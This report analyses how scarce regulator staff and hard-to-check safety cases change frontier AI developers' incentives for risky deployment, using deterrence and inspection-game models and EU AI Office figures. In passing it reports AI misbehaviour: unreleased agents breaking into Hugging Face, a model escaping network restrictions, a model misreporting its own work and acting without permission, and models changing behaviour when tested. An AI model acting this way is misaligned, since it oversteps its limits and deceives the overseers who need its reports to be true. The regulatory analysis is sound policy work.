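# How limited regulator attention and opaque safety cases affect AI developers' deployment choices

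## The deployment decision, the safety case and the regulator's attention

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. When it finishes a model, it must decide what to do with it, and the decision affects people who have no dealings with the company. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) noted in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the models of 2024 could already help with cyber-attacks, and later ones may help to make biological weapons or act so independently that people struggle to control them. Laws in California and the European Union now put safety duties on the largest developers, but a regulator with few staff may never read a developer's argument that a release is safe.

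### The developer's options

Deployment means putting a model to use, publicly or not. If a model is ready but the company's own tests have raised a doubt about it, the company can release it anyway, release it in stages, keep it for internal use, delay, or hold it back altogether.

Full release earns the developer the most money soonest and gives customers a better tool. If the model has a serious flaw, customers and third parties bear the harm. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw the weights (the numbers that make up the model) once it has published them.

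In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a few vetted customers, or locks its most dangerous functions, and widens access later. The developer earns less at first, but it learns from early use and exposes fewer people to a mistake. Locks matter most for a model such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made stronger safeguards a condition of release.

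Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the developer's own company, can harm outsiders even though it looks like the careful choice. The developer gets almost all of the benefit. Anthropic, for instance, said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had not released broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI itself described a milder problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), reporting that a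 model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored part of the access.

Delay puts some of the burden of risk back on the developer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security brought significant costs and delays to research, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covered. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on OpenAI's own account, says there was another pause of 11 days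 after a model in training got through a gap in its network restrictions on 20 September. Customers wait during such pauses and rivals may take sales, while most of the people who benefit will never know they were at risk.

Holding a model back costs even more, though the developer doesn't lose its whole investment. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had done, and pushed ahead on tasks without permission. The company hopes to train later models from the same base. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

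That remark points to the easy cases, where a flaw annoys paying customers and the developer has its own reasons to wait. The developer has much less reason to wait when a flaw mainly hurts people who aren't its customers, unless somebody makes it pay for the harm. thezvi would accept some expected damage from training if it were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay. This doesn't work if the damage has no such limit, because no company can compensate for a catastrophe that exceeds its resources.

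A risky deployment here means one without the delay or safeguards that a fully informed regulator would require. It can be a public release, a restricted release or internal use. A developer is tempted to go ahead with a risky deployment whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss from getting caught, and that loss depends on whether anyone competent examines the safety argument.

### What a safety case contains

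A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following design rules made companies think about the safety of the whole system. In the nuclear and railway industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer successfully argues otherwise.

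Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. A simplified version, with only one line of argument, follows.

- **Claim.** The model does not pose an unacceptable risk in this use. They set the line at a chance of one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- **Argument.** The model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. Experts have named the abilities it would need, and it lacks them.
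- **Evidence.** The developer supplies a report on how it identified the risks, the experts' reasoning, the results of the capability tests, and a report from outside testers who tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model.

The case also has a scope, meaning the conditions under which it holds. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software. Once the model's capabilities exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

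The safety case depends more on its argument than on its test scores, so a reviewer who checks only the scores misses most of it. Suppose the model fails all of 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), that result excludes, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above about 1 per cent. To get from there to a risk of one in ten million per year, the developer has to reason about who would attempt the task, how often, and what else they would need.

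It is unclear whether safety cases suit advanced AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by defining the system's boundaries and operating conditions, and usually focus on intended use rather than deliberate abuse. This approach is poorly suited to a general-purpose model that millions of people use for anything they like, and Long argues that applying it immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. Buhl and colleagues concede that even in older industries there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and some critics say they create false assurance.

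### Safety frameworks, system cards and OpenAI's September statement

Developers publish a good deal about safety, but most of it is not a safety case. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding when to hold back. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. The framework applies to every model the company makes, whereas a safety case concerns one model in one use. A safety case has to show that the developer followed its framework and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

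A system card is a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. It may contain much of the evidence a safety case would need, but it generally lacks an argument connecting the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough for the way it is sold. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

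OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would rise to the level of a safety case, but the paper treats that as an "aspirational north star" rather than a requirement. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out both internal and external deployment. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all OpenAI employees, would approve a run. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, and doubts that the guidelines, even fully carried out, would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

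Seven weeks later, OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November. The company says that it has introduced a safety case process, that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release, and that these requirements slow its releases. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is a real change if OpenAI carries it out, but the account comes from the company, and its own people judge the safety cases.

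### Safety cases compared with specific rules

Instead of requiring safety cases, a regulator could set specific rules, such as which tests developers must run and which safeguards they must install. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches, drawing mostly on experience in other industries.

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of safeguards | The regulator chooses, with less information and expertise | The developer chooses, and must justify the choice |
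| Change in technology | Rules date quickly and take long to amend | Methods can change with each system |
| Work of review | Fairly clear-cut checks, after costly drafting and updating | A bespoke, subjective and costly judgement each time |
| Public scrutiny | Rules are usually public, clear and of manageable length | Cases may be partly secret, long and technical |
| Likely failure | A loophole in the rule | An inadequate case that passes review |
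| Industry influence | Lobbying while the regulator writes the rule | Undue favours in individual judgements, and reliance on industry for knowledge |

They find that neither safety cases nor rules are better in general. Several conditions that favour safety cases seem to hold for frontier AI: nobody is sure which precise measures work, the technology changes fast, and only a handful of well-funded companies would have to file them. But rules are often cheaper to comply with and give developers more legal certainty.

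For a regulator with few staff, the most important difference is probably the timing of the work, since rules take staff time when the regulator writes them, while safety cases take it again with every filing. The argument that developers should choose the safeguards because they know more also has a weakness, because the same knowledge gap makes it harder for the regulator to judge whether they chose well. Buhl and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as published guidance on how the regulator reviews cases, explanations of individual decisions, and audits of the regulator itself, but these all take staff time too.

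Much also depends on the default rule, which determines what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a licensing system, a plant stays shut until the regulator approves its safety case. A government could instead require AI developers to file safety cases for information only, with no power to stop a deployment. The developer could then release the model on schedule even if nobody had read the filing.

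### Two kinds of opacity

Opacity is the degree to which a reader cannot check a safety case. It has two quite different sources.

One source of opacity is material that the developer withholds. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models from within the company. The terms for one of them, Apollo Research, are generous but still allow withholding. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers of the published report will therefore sometimes know that evidence is missing without being able to weigh it.

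The other source is material that the developer shows but the reader cannot check. The document may run to hundreds of pages, or rest on methods that few people outside the company understand. Sometimes nobody can check the evidence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if its owner disclosed it. Recent frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and Rost argues that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve that problem. Rost's hypothesis is that this problem replaces secrecy as models improve, but it rests on six cases that Rost rated alone. The paper is better evidence that the two problems differ than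 that one always replaces the other.

The remedies also differ. A legal duty to disclose can bring out withheld material. A reader who has the document but cannot follow it needs time, skill or better science. The duty provides none of these, and it may make matters worse if the developer complies by sending much more material.

### Regulator attention

Regulator attention is the expert hours and access that a regulator can devote to checking developers. The embedded assessments give a rough idea of how many hours a serious review takes. For example, Apollo is sending six people into OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months, to assess four claims about whether models might covertly work against their developer. Those claims cover part of the safety argument at one company.

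Expertise is scarce because most of the people who have it work for the developers. According to ITPro, the access given to OpenAI's assessors includes, depending on the evaluation, saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers. A regulator without such access has to rely on what the developer chose to write. Having one of expertise, access or time cannot easily make up for a lack of another. For example, an expert with a month to spare and no access can find errors of reasoning in a safety case, but not a test result that the developer left out.

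A government body can also pay close attention to AI developers without having authority over them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, draws on three years of testing frontier models but states that the Institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for their developers. The Institute has expertise that many regulators lack, but developers face no penalty from it for ignoring its advice.

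This report is about how much more risk a developer takes when a regulator can examine few safety cases and cannot fully check even those, and under what conditions compulsory disclosure reduces that risk. It starts with the developer's calculation and estimates of how much scrutiny a filing will actually get. It then covers the signs that opacity serves the developer, ways to review a case in limited time, whether disclosure must be compulsory, and how developers adapt once it is. Next, it uses the penalties in current laws to put real figures into the calculation, and looks at how much a small staff can review by allocating reviews well and using outside reviewers. Finally, it tests the predictions against what developers did in 2025 and 2026.

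## Working out when a risky deployment pays

A developer that treats a risky deployment purely as a business decision compares what it gains with what it expects to lose. The gain from risk, G, is what it earns or saves by choosing the risky deployment over the safe course. It loses only if two things happen. The regulator has to pick its filing for an in-depth examination, which happens with probability a (the review rate), and the reviewers have to find the flaw, which they do with probability d (the detection rate) if a serious flaw is there. Detection costs the developer F, a sum that covers fines, delay, lost sales and damage to its reputation. The risky deployment pays when

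G > a × d × F

The developer keeps G in this formula even when the regulator catches it, so any profit that detection wipes out belongs in F.

Economists have reasoned about crime in this way since Gary Becker's 1968 work, which is the starting point for *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Durlauf and Nagin write the comparison in terms of expected utility, which allows for people who dislike gambles. The dollar version is rougher, but it suits a large company better than an individual criminal.

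### Four reviews for twenty filings

Suppose a regulator receives 20 safety cases a year and has the staff to examine 4 of them, chosen at random, so that a = 0.2. Its reviewers find a serious flaw half the time (d = 0.5), and the risky course is worth $50 million to the developer. The regulator then catches a risky deployment 10 per cent of the time, and F must exceed $500 million before the developer prefers to wait. These numbers are invented to show how the quantities interact and are not estimates.

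If opacity halves d to 0.25, the regulator catches one risky deployment in twenty. Deterrence now requires either that F exceed $1 billion or that the regulator examine 8 filings instead of 4. An opaque safety case therefore weakens deterrence as much as losing half the reviewers would, which gives some developers a reason to write one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from a similar calculation that better detection or better targeting matters more than extra auditors. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 data controls and spots 80 per cent of the faults in those it checks. One audit therefore has a 32 per cent chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits have a 68.6 per cent chance. Doubling a and doubling d have the same effect in the formula, so the preference rests on cost, because automated checks of data controls can improve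 detection almost for free. That saving can't be counted on for safety cases, where each review requires a fresh judgement. Repeated reviews also help less. Three years of reviews in the running example would expose a persistent flaw 27 per cent of the time, but a frontier model may be obsolete, or may already have caused harm, before the third review.

The developer may not know whether its model has a serious flaw. If it still thinks a flaw is as likely as not after running its own tests, it will halve the expected loss, and F must again exceed $1 billion to deter deployment, even though the safety case is perfectly clear. The developer's uncertainty weakens deterrence in the same way as a safety case that is opaque to the regulator.

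### When the regulator chooses whether to review

So far the review rate has been fixed, but a regulator with discretion reviews more when it expects trouble and less when it expects to find nothing. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as if it were part of nature. He analyses drivers and traffic police, and extends the argument to regulated industries.

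The standard tool is the inspection game. Let k be the cost of one review, and H the harm that the regulator averts when it catches a violation. The table lists each side's payoff for each combination of choices, with the developer's first.

| | Regulator reviews | Regulator does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0; −k | 0; 0 |
| Developer takes the risk | G − dF; −k − (1 − d)H | G; −H |

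If dF is larger than G and dH is larger than k, no pair of fixed choices is stable. When the regulator reviews every filing, developers avoid the risk. Reviewing then gains the regulator nothing, so it stops. Developers start taking the risk again, and reviews become worthwhile. The only equilibrium is a mixture, in which the regulator reviews some filings and developers take the risk some of the time.

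In the mixture, neither side has a reason to change. The developer is indifferent when its gain equals its expected loss, G = a × d × F, so the review rate is a = G/(dF). If a developer takes the risk with probability p, a review averts harm worth p × d × H on average. The regulator is indifferent when that equals k, so p = k/(dH).

Suppose a review costs $10 million and catching a violation averts $200 million of harm. If F is $500 million, the regulator reviews 20 per cent of the 20 filings, or 4, which is the most it can manage. Developers take the risk in 10 per cent of filings, or 2 of the 20.

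Tsebelis argues that the same frequencies emerge without deliberate randomising if both sides drift towards whatever worked better last time. Agarwal and colleagues, however, study a closely related game in which one AI model answers questions and another audits the answers, and find that players who learn by gradual adjustment do not generally converge on the mixed equilibrium. Conduct may therefore swing around the 10 per cent level, with lax years and crackdowns, rather than settle at it.

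### How opacity exhausts the regulator

Opacity does more harm in this game than in the basic condition because it makes a review more expensive as well as less likely to succeed. For example, it might double the cost of a review, k, to $20 million and halve the chance that the review succeeds, d, to 0.25.

| | Clear safety cases | Opaque safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate needed to deter | 0.2 (4 filings) | 0.4 (8 filings) |
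| Share taking the risk, if the regulator has enough staff | 10% | 40% |
| Share taking the risk, with staff for 4 reviews | 10% | 100% |

The jump to 100 per cent comes from the limit on the regulator's staff. Even with all of them working at capacity, the regulator can threaten an expected loss of only 0.2 × 0.25 × $500 million, or $25 million. The gain is $50 million, so every developer that cares only about money takes the risk.

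Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) found both effects in *The Tax Compliance Game*, a model of American taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service. When audits become more expensive, the agency wants to do fewer. Taxpayers respond by cheating more, which makes the average audit more productive, until the agency is willing to audit a suspicious return as often as before. The higher cost therefore increases cheating rather than reducing the audit rate for suspicious returns. They also expect complexity in the tax law, the nearest thing in their model to opacity, to raise cheating for this reason.

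They also find that when an agency's budget is too small for the required audit rate, every taxpayer who acts strategically cheats. But they warn that this result arises largely because the model has only two income levels, so taxpayers either comply or don't. With a range of incomes, people choose how much to hide, and a tight budget reduces compliance but doesn't eliminate it.

The same caution applies to the 100 per cent figure, because developers differ in what they stand to gain and can skip some safeguards while keeping others. Suppose their gains are spread evenly between nothing and $100 million, instead of all being $50 million. With four reviews of clear safety cases, developers face a threatened loss of $50 million, and half are willing to take the risk. With opaque cases, the threatened loss is $25 million, and three quarters are willing. That is a serious deterioration, but far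 smaller than the rise from 10 per cent to 100, so the direction of the effect is much more believable than its size.

An opaque enough safety case can also stop reviews altogether. Once k exceeds dH, a review costs more than the harm it is expected to avert, even if every developer is taking the risk. With d at 0.25, this happens when a review costs more than $50 million.

H also has to be the harm as the regulator weighs it. If most victims live abroad and the regulator counts only $50 million of the $200 million, developers will take the risk in 40 per cent of filings even when safety cases are clear. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models an extreme version of this with users, AI developers and regulators. In its baseline version, regulators pay for enforcement and get nothing for catching an unsafe developer, so they are always better off not enforcing, however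 severe the punishment for developers. Regulators start to enforce once the government rewards them for catches, or once users can see how well a regulator performs and refuse to adopt AI systems under a bad one, provided that enforcement isn't too expensive.

### Why a larger fine may not reduce violations

The penalty F affects the review rate but not how often developers take the risk, which is k/(dH). If the legislature doubles F to $1 billion, the required review rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The regulator has no reason to do more, so it cuts its reviews from 4 to 2, and developers still take the risk 10 per cent of the time. Tsebelis proves that this result holds generally for the game, with rewards as well as punishments. If a government paid developers for being careful, it would also end up with fewer reviews and the same amount of risk.

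The public saves no money overall. Two fewer reviews save $20 million a year, but the regulator now catches one violation every ten years instead of one every five, and the additional harm comes to $20 million a year.

This conclusion depends on conditions that a real regulator may not meet, one of which is having staff to spare. In the opaque example, the regulator is short of staff, and a fine just above $1 billion lowers the required review rate to the 4 filings it can manage. The share of developers taking the risk then drops from 100 to 40 per cent. A larger fine can therefore greatly reduce violations when a regulator is overstretched, up to the point where it has enough staff for the required reviews.

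The conclusion also requires a regulator that places no value on the fines themselves. In the basic model of Graetz and colleagues, the tax agency maximises revenue, including fines, so a larger fine makes audits more attractive and reduces both cheating and auditing. Cheating stops depending on the size of the fine only when they assume that the agency gives fines no weight. If the regulator in the running example counted a $500 million fine as income on top of the averted harm, developers would take the risk about 3 per cent of the time, and doubling the fine would bring that below 2 per cent. A regulator that values fines this highly might also pursue violations that did not occur.

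*Crime and Punishment*, an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), took up objections to the argument soon after it appeared. Bianco objects that the players meet repeatedly, and Ordeshook that two players are too few. Bianco's objection applies especially to frontier AI, because the same few companies will file repeatedly. A regulator that catches one of them can examine everything it files for years afterwards, which adds to F.

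The evidence on actual behaviour is mixed. Tsebelis cites a 1978 review of research on crime that found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter, but failing to find an effect is weak support for a theory that predicts none. Laboratory experiments are more informative. In them, higher punishments reduce inspections, as the game predicts, but they also reduce offending more than the equilibrium predicts. A larger fine therefore probably deters some risky deployments, but fewer than the basic condition suggests, because reduced scrutiny offsets part of its effect.

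### What commitment changes

The outcome changes if the regulator can commit to a review rate before developers decide, because a is then fixed and the basic condition applies again. With F slightly above $500 million, guaranteeing 4 reviews a year makes every developer wait, so the reviews cost $40 million a year and no harm occurs. Without the guarantee, the regulator spends the same amount on the same number of reviews, but developers make 2 risky deployments a year, and those it fails to catch do $360 million of harm on average.

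Larger fines also deter risky deployment again when the regulator commits to reviews in advance. If the fine F is $1 billion, the regulator can either guarantee 2 reviews, which is enough, or guarantee 4 and deter any developer whose gain is below $100 million.

The promise to conduct reviews is hard to keep. Once every developer complies, the reviews find nothing, and a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for them. Graetz and colleagues exclude announced audit policies from their model for this reason. They call them "empty threats" because taxpayers know the agency will want to abandon the policy once tax returns arrive. Tsebelis considers police who move first, but he lets them relax once drivers obey, so his result does not cover a regulator legally required to follow its plan. A statute can impose that requirement. India's data protection rules, for example, require an independent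 audit of significant data-handling companies every year, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing.

Developers' choices also depend on whether they believe the review rate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that people who cannot observe audits respond to the rate they expect, which may be lower than the true one. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, Lukyanov (2025) models how this belief can weaken. A firm does not know whether its inspector is functioning or permanently short of capacity, and each period without an audit makes the firm think a shortage is more likely. After enough periods without an audit, every firm that acts strategically violates the rules, even if the inspector is functioning and trying as hard as it can.

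To simplify, suppose developers in the running example think it equally likely that the regulator examines 20 per cent of filings or, for lack of access and expertise, only 5 per cent. The average is 12.5 per cent, so with F at $1 billion and d at 0.5, they expect to lose $62.5 million, and they wait. Then one developer sees five of its filings in a row go unexamined. By Bayes's rule, it should now put the chance that the regulator examines only 5 per cent at about 70 per cent. Its expected loss falls to about $47 million, and the risky deployment pays. Even if the regulator examines 20 per cent of filings, about one developer in three would see five in a row go unexamined.

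Lukyanov cautions that the silence needed to trigger violations can be extremely long if firms are patient. Even an audit that finds nothing can undo the effect of that silence, because it proves that the inspector is able to audit. A regulator with few staff can use this by publishing every review it completes, including the clean ones. A developer whose own filings went unread can then still see that 4 others were read.

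### False accusations

Reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction. Let e be the chance that a review wrongly finds a serious flaw in a careful developer's case. A careful developer then loses F with probability a × e, and a reckless one with probability a × d. Because the developer faces some danger of punishment whatever it does, only the difference between the two rates deters it. The risky deployment pays when

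G > a × (d − e) × F

With e at 0.1, F must exceed $625 million in the clear case instead of $500 million. The fine must be much larger in the opaque case, because a reviewer who cannot follow the argument misses real flaws, which lowers d, and may also see flaws that aren't there, which raises e. With d at 0.25 and e still at 0.1, F must exceed about $1.7 billion. If e rises to 0.2, F must exceed $5 billion. If e reaches d, the reviewer is as likely to find fault with a sound safety case as with a flawed one, so no fine deters the developer.

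Larger fines could deter reckless developers, but careful developers would pay them too. With a $5 billion fine and e at 0.2, a careful developer would expect to lose $200 million on every filing. It might sensibly stop offering its models in that country, or hold back a safe model. Better detection and fewer errors deter reckless developers without this side effect.

The risk of false accusations also makes the regulator less willing to review. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues solve, the auditor incurs a penalty for each false alarm. The larger the penalty, the more misconduct it takes to make auditing worthwhile.

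### Rivals

G depends on what other developers do. Suppose the $50 million is the cost of a delay if rivals also wait, and a rival's release during the delay would cost the developer a further $100 million in lost customers. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance of such a release, G is $100 million. F must then exceed $1 billion, the same threshold as if opacity had halved the detection rate.

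Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. If F is $750 million in the clear case, the expected loss is $75 million. When all developers expect each other to wait, G is $50 million, so they wait. When they expect each other to rush, G is $150 million, so they rush. Both outcomes are stable, and a developer switches from waiting to rushing when it thinks the chance of a rival's release is above 25 per cent. F would have to exceed $1.5 billion to rule out rushing altogether. A regulator can get developers to wait with half that if it convinces them that their rivals are also under scrutiny, which is another reason to make reviews visible.

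Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study a full race in *To regulate or not*. Developers that skip safety move faster by a factor s, but run a risk r of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than everything earned on the way, developers as a group do better being safe if r exceeds 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads among them only if r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Regulation helps when the risk is between these thresholds, because nearly all developers then skip safety even though all would be better off if everyone were safe.

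Their model also includes a chance that an unsafe developer is caught and loses that round's earnings. This chance appears in neither threshold for the short race because the penalty is too small relative to the prize. This is the basic condition with a very large G and a modest F.

Han and colleagues conclude that below the lower threshold regulation does harm, because it slows a race worth winning quickly. That conclusion should not guide policy on frontier models, because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They also examine disasters that spread to competitors, but a risky deployment mainly endangers people who aren't racing.

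### Limited ability to pay

The traditional response to a shortage of inspectors is to raise the penalty, since a × d × F stays the same if F doubles while a halves. Graetz and colleagues repeat a joke that this reasoning leads to "hanging with probability zero". In practice, the penalty is limited by what the company can lose. If a developer has only $300 million to lose, its expected loss in the clear case is at most $30 million, however large the statutory fine, which is less than a gain of $50 million. To deter that developer, the regulator would have to examine 7 of the 20 filings, or 14 if the safety cases were opaque.

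Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay for the harm it may cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats being judgment-proof and competition as distortions that may affect frontier AI developers. It also raises the possibility that the industry is too big to fail. A developer that expects a government rescue has less to lose than its net worth.

Rich developers have this problem too, but only with larger harms. A company worth $100 billion has good reason to fear a $1 billion fine. But F stops growing once the company has lost everything, so its expected loss is the same whether its model does $100 billion or $1 trillion of damage. Penalties after the fact are therefore weakest for the largest harms, and a regulator needs the power to stop deployments that could cause them. The section on penalties covers the fines that current laws allow.

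### What the calculation leaves out

The model does not include employees. Many researchers at frontier developers care about safety, and some would leave over a deployment they thought reckless. If replacing them cost $20 million, G would fall from $50 million to $30 million, and a fine of just over $300 million would be enough to deter the deployment, compared with $500 million before. Unlike a fine, this cost arises even when no regulator reads the filing, because the staff already know what the company did.

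The calculation also assumes that the developer's owners and managers don't themselves care about safety. If they counted a tenth of the $200 million of expected harm as their own loss, G would fall by another $20 million. This correction seems realistic for some companies, though outsiders can't easily tell which ones.

Developers who would never take the risk may not reduce the total number of risky deployments, however, when the regulator chooses its own review rate. Graetz and colleagues include "habitual compliers" in their model, taxpayers who report honestly regardless of the odds. The more of them there are, the less an audit is likely to find, so the remaining taxpayers can cheat more often before the agency responds. If 10 of the 20 developers would never take the risk, and the regulator cannot tell them apart from the rest, the other 10 take it 20 per cent of the time, and the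 total stays at 2 risky deployments a year. Such developers do reduce the total when the regulator's staff are already doing all the reviews they can. In the opaque example, there would be 10 risky deployments instead of 20.

Regulators can also learn of violations without reading safety cases, for example if a model fails in public or an employee talks to a journalist. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such exposure, the overall chance of detection in the clear case rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent, and a loss of about $345 million is enough to deter the developer. Exposure matters relatively more in the opaque case, where it nearly doubles the chance of detection from 5 per cent.

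These omissions make the calculation too pessimistic about developers. Treating the company as a single person causes an error in the opposite direction. The manager who approves a release may earn a bonus on it this year, while shareholders may pay the penalty three years later. Such a manager counts most of G and very little of F.

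## Estimating how much scrutiny a filing will get

A regulator's review rate and detection rate both depend on how many expert hours it has for each filing. An outsider can estimate those hours from four numbers:

hours per filing = staff × hours per person × share of time on reviews ÷ number of filings

A regulator with 36 staff who each work 1,600 hours a year and spend a quarter of that time on reviews would have 14,400 hours a year for reviewing. If 40 filings arrived that year, each would get 360 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's time. The staff count comes from the European Union's AI Office, and the other three numbers are assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time.

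| Change to the example | Hours per filing |
|---|---|
| None | 360 |
| 42 staff instead of 36 | 420 |
| A tenth of their time on reviews | 144 |
| Half of their time on reviews | 720 |
| 80 filings a year | 180 |
| Only 24 of the 36 can evaluate a model | 240 |

Headcount matters least here because reports of it differ by only a few people, even though it gets most of the press coverage. The share of time spent on reviews is harder to observe, and estimates of it could easily be off by a factor of two.

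The average is also based on every filing being a new argument, but many will be updates to an earlier one. Suppose 10 of the 40 filings are new and the other 30 are updates that take a fifth as long to review. The same staff can then spend 900 hours on each new case and 180 on each update. A regulator that deals with the same few companies every year should save some time this way, if the developers say clearly what has changed.

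When many developers file at once, the regulator has less time for each filing than the annual average. If ten file in the same month, perhaps because each is racing the others, the staff have 1,200 hours for all ten, or 120 hours each.

### How many hours a review needs

System cards give a rough idea of how much there is to read. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, has 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. The company published six system cards between February and November 2025, counting one addendum. Seven developers at that pace would produce about 40 a year, so the illustration's number of filings is plausible.

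If three specialists each read a 120-page document at 10 pages an hour, they would use 36 of the 360 hours available. If the developer sent 1,000 pages instead, reading would take 300 hours and leave 60 for checking the claims.

Checking takes much longer. Apollo Research's 24 person-months inside OpenAI come to about 3,200 hours, assuming the same working year. The illustrative unit could do four and a half assessments of that size a year, which would put the review rate, a, at 0.11 for 40 filings. If the staff also spent 40 hours screening each filing, they would have time for four assessments, and a would fall to 0.1. If reviews took half as long and there were no screening, a would be about 0.23.

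A regulator could instead give every filing its 360 hours and claim to have reviewed them all. The review rate, *a*, would be 1, but reviewers with a ninth of Apollo's time would presumably find fewer flaws, so the detection rate, *d*, would be lower. Anyone estimating *a* therefore has to say how thorough a review must be to count. A published number of "completed reviews" is of little use for deterrence unless the hours spent on each are published too.

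### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes what those companies have to send it. A developer must notify the Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Developers that have signed a voluntary code of practice, of which there are 24, also submit a safety framework and then a report on each model's evaluation results and safeguards. Serious incidents require further reports.

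The model report is the nearest EU equivalent to the filing in the running example. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions. Developers don't need the Office's approval to release, so a model may be in public use for three weeks before a reviewer has anything to read. If the review then takes four months, the developer may have a newer model by the time it is finished. The code also lets developers choose methods they consider "appropriate" and justify the choice, so a reviewer can't use the same checklist for every report.

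The Office is much larger than the part of it that can do this work. The European Commission has put the Office's staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. In a later parliamentary answer, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave a total of more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Dividing the whole Office's time by 40 filings would give 1,400 hours each, about four times too many.

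Press counts of the safety unit in 2026 are slightly lower than Virkkunen's. The figure of 36 comes from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37. An AI researcher quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimated about 35. A New York Times report from late September, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, gives a figure of about 40. The differences may come from vacancies or from who counts as staff, and they have little effect on the time available per filing, which would be 350 hours with 35 people and 400 with 40.

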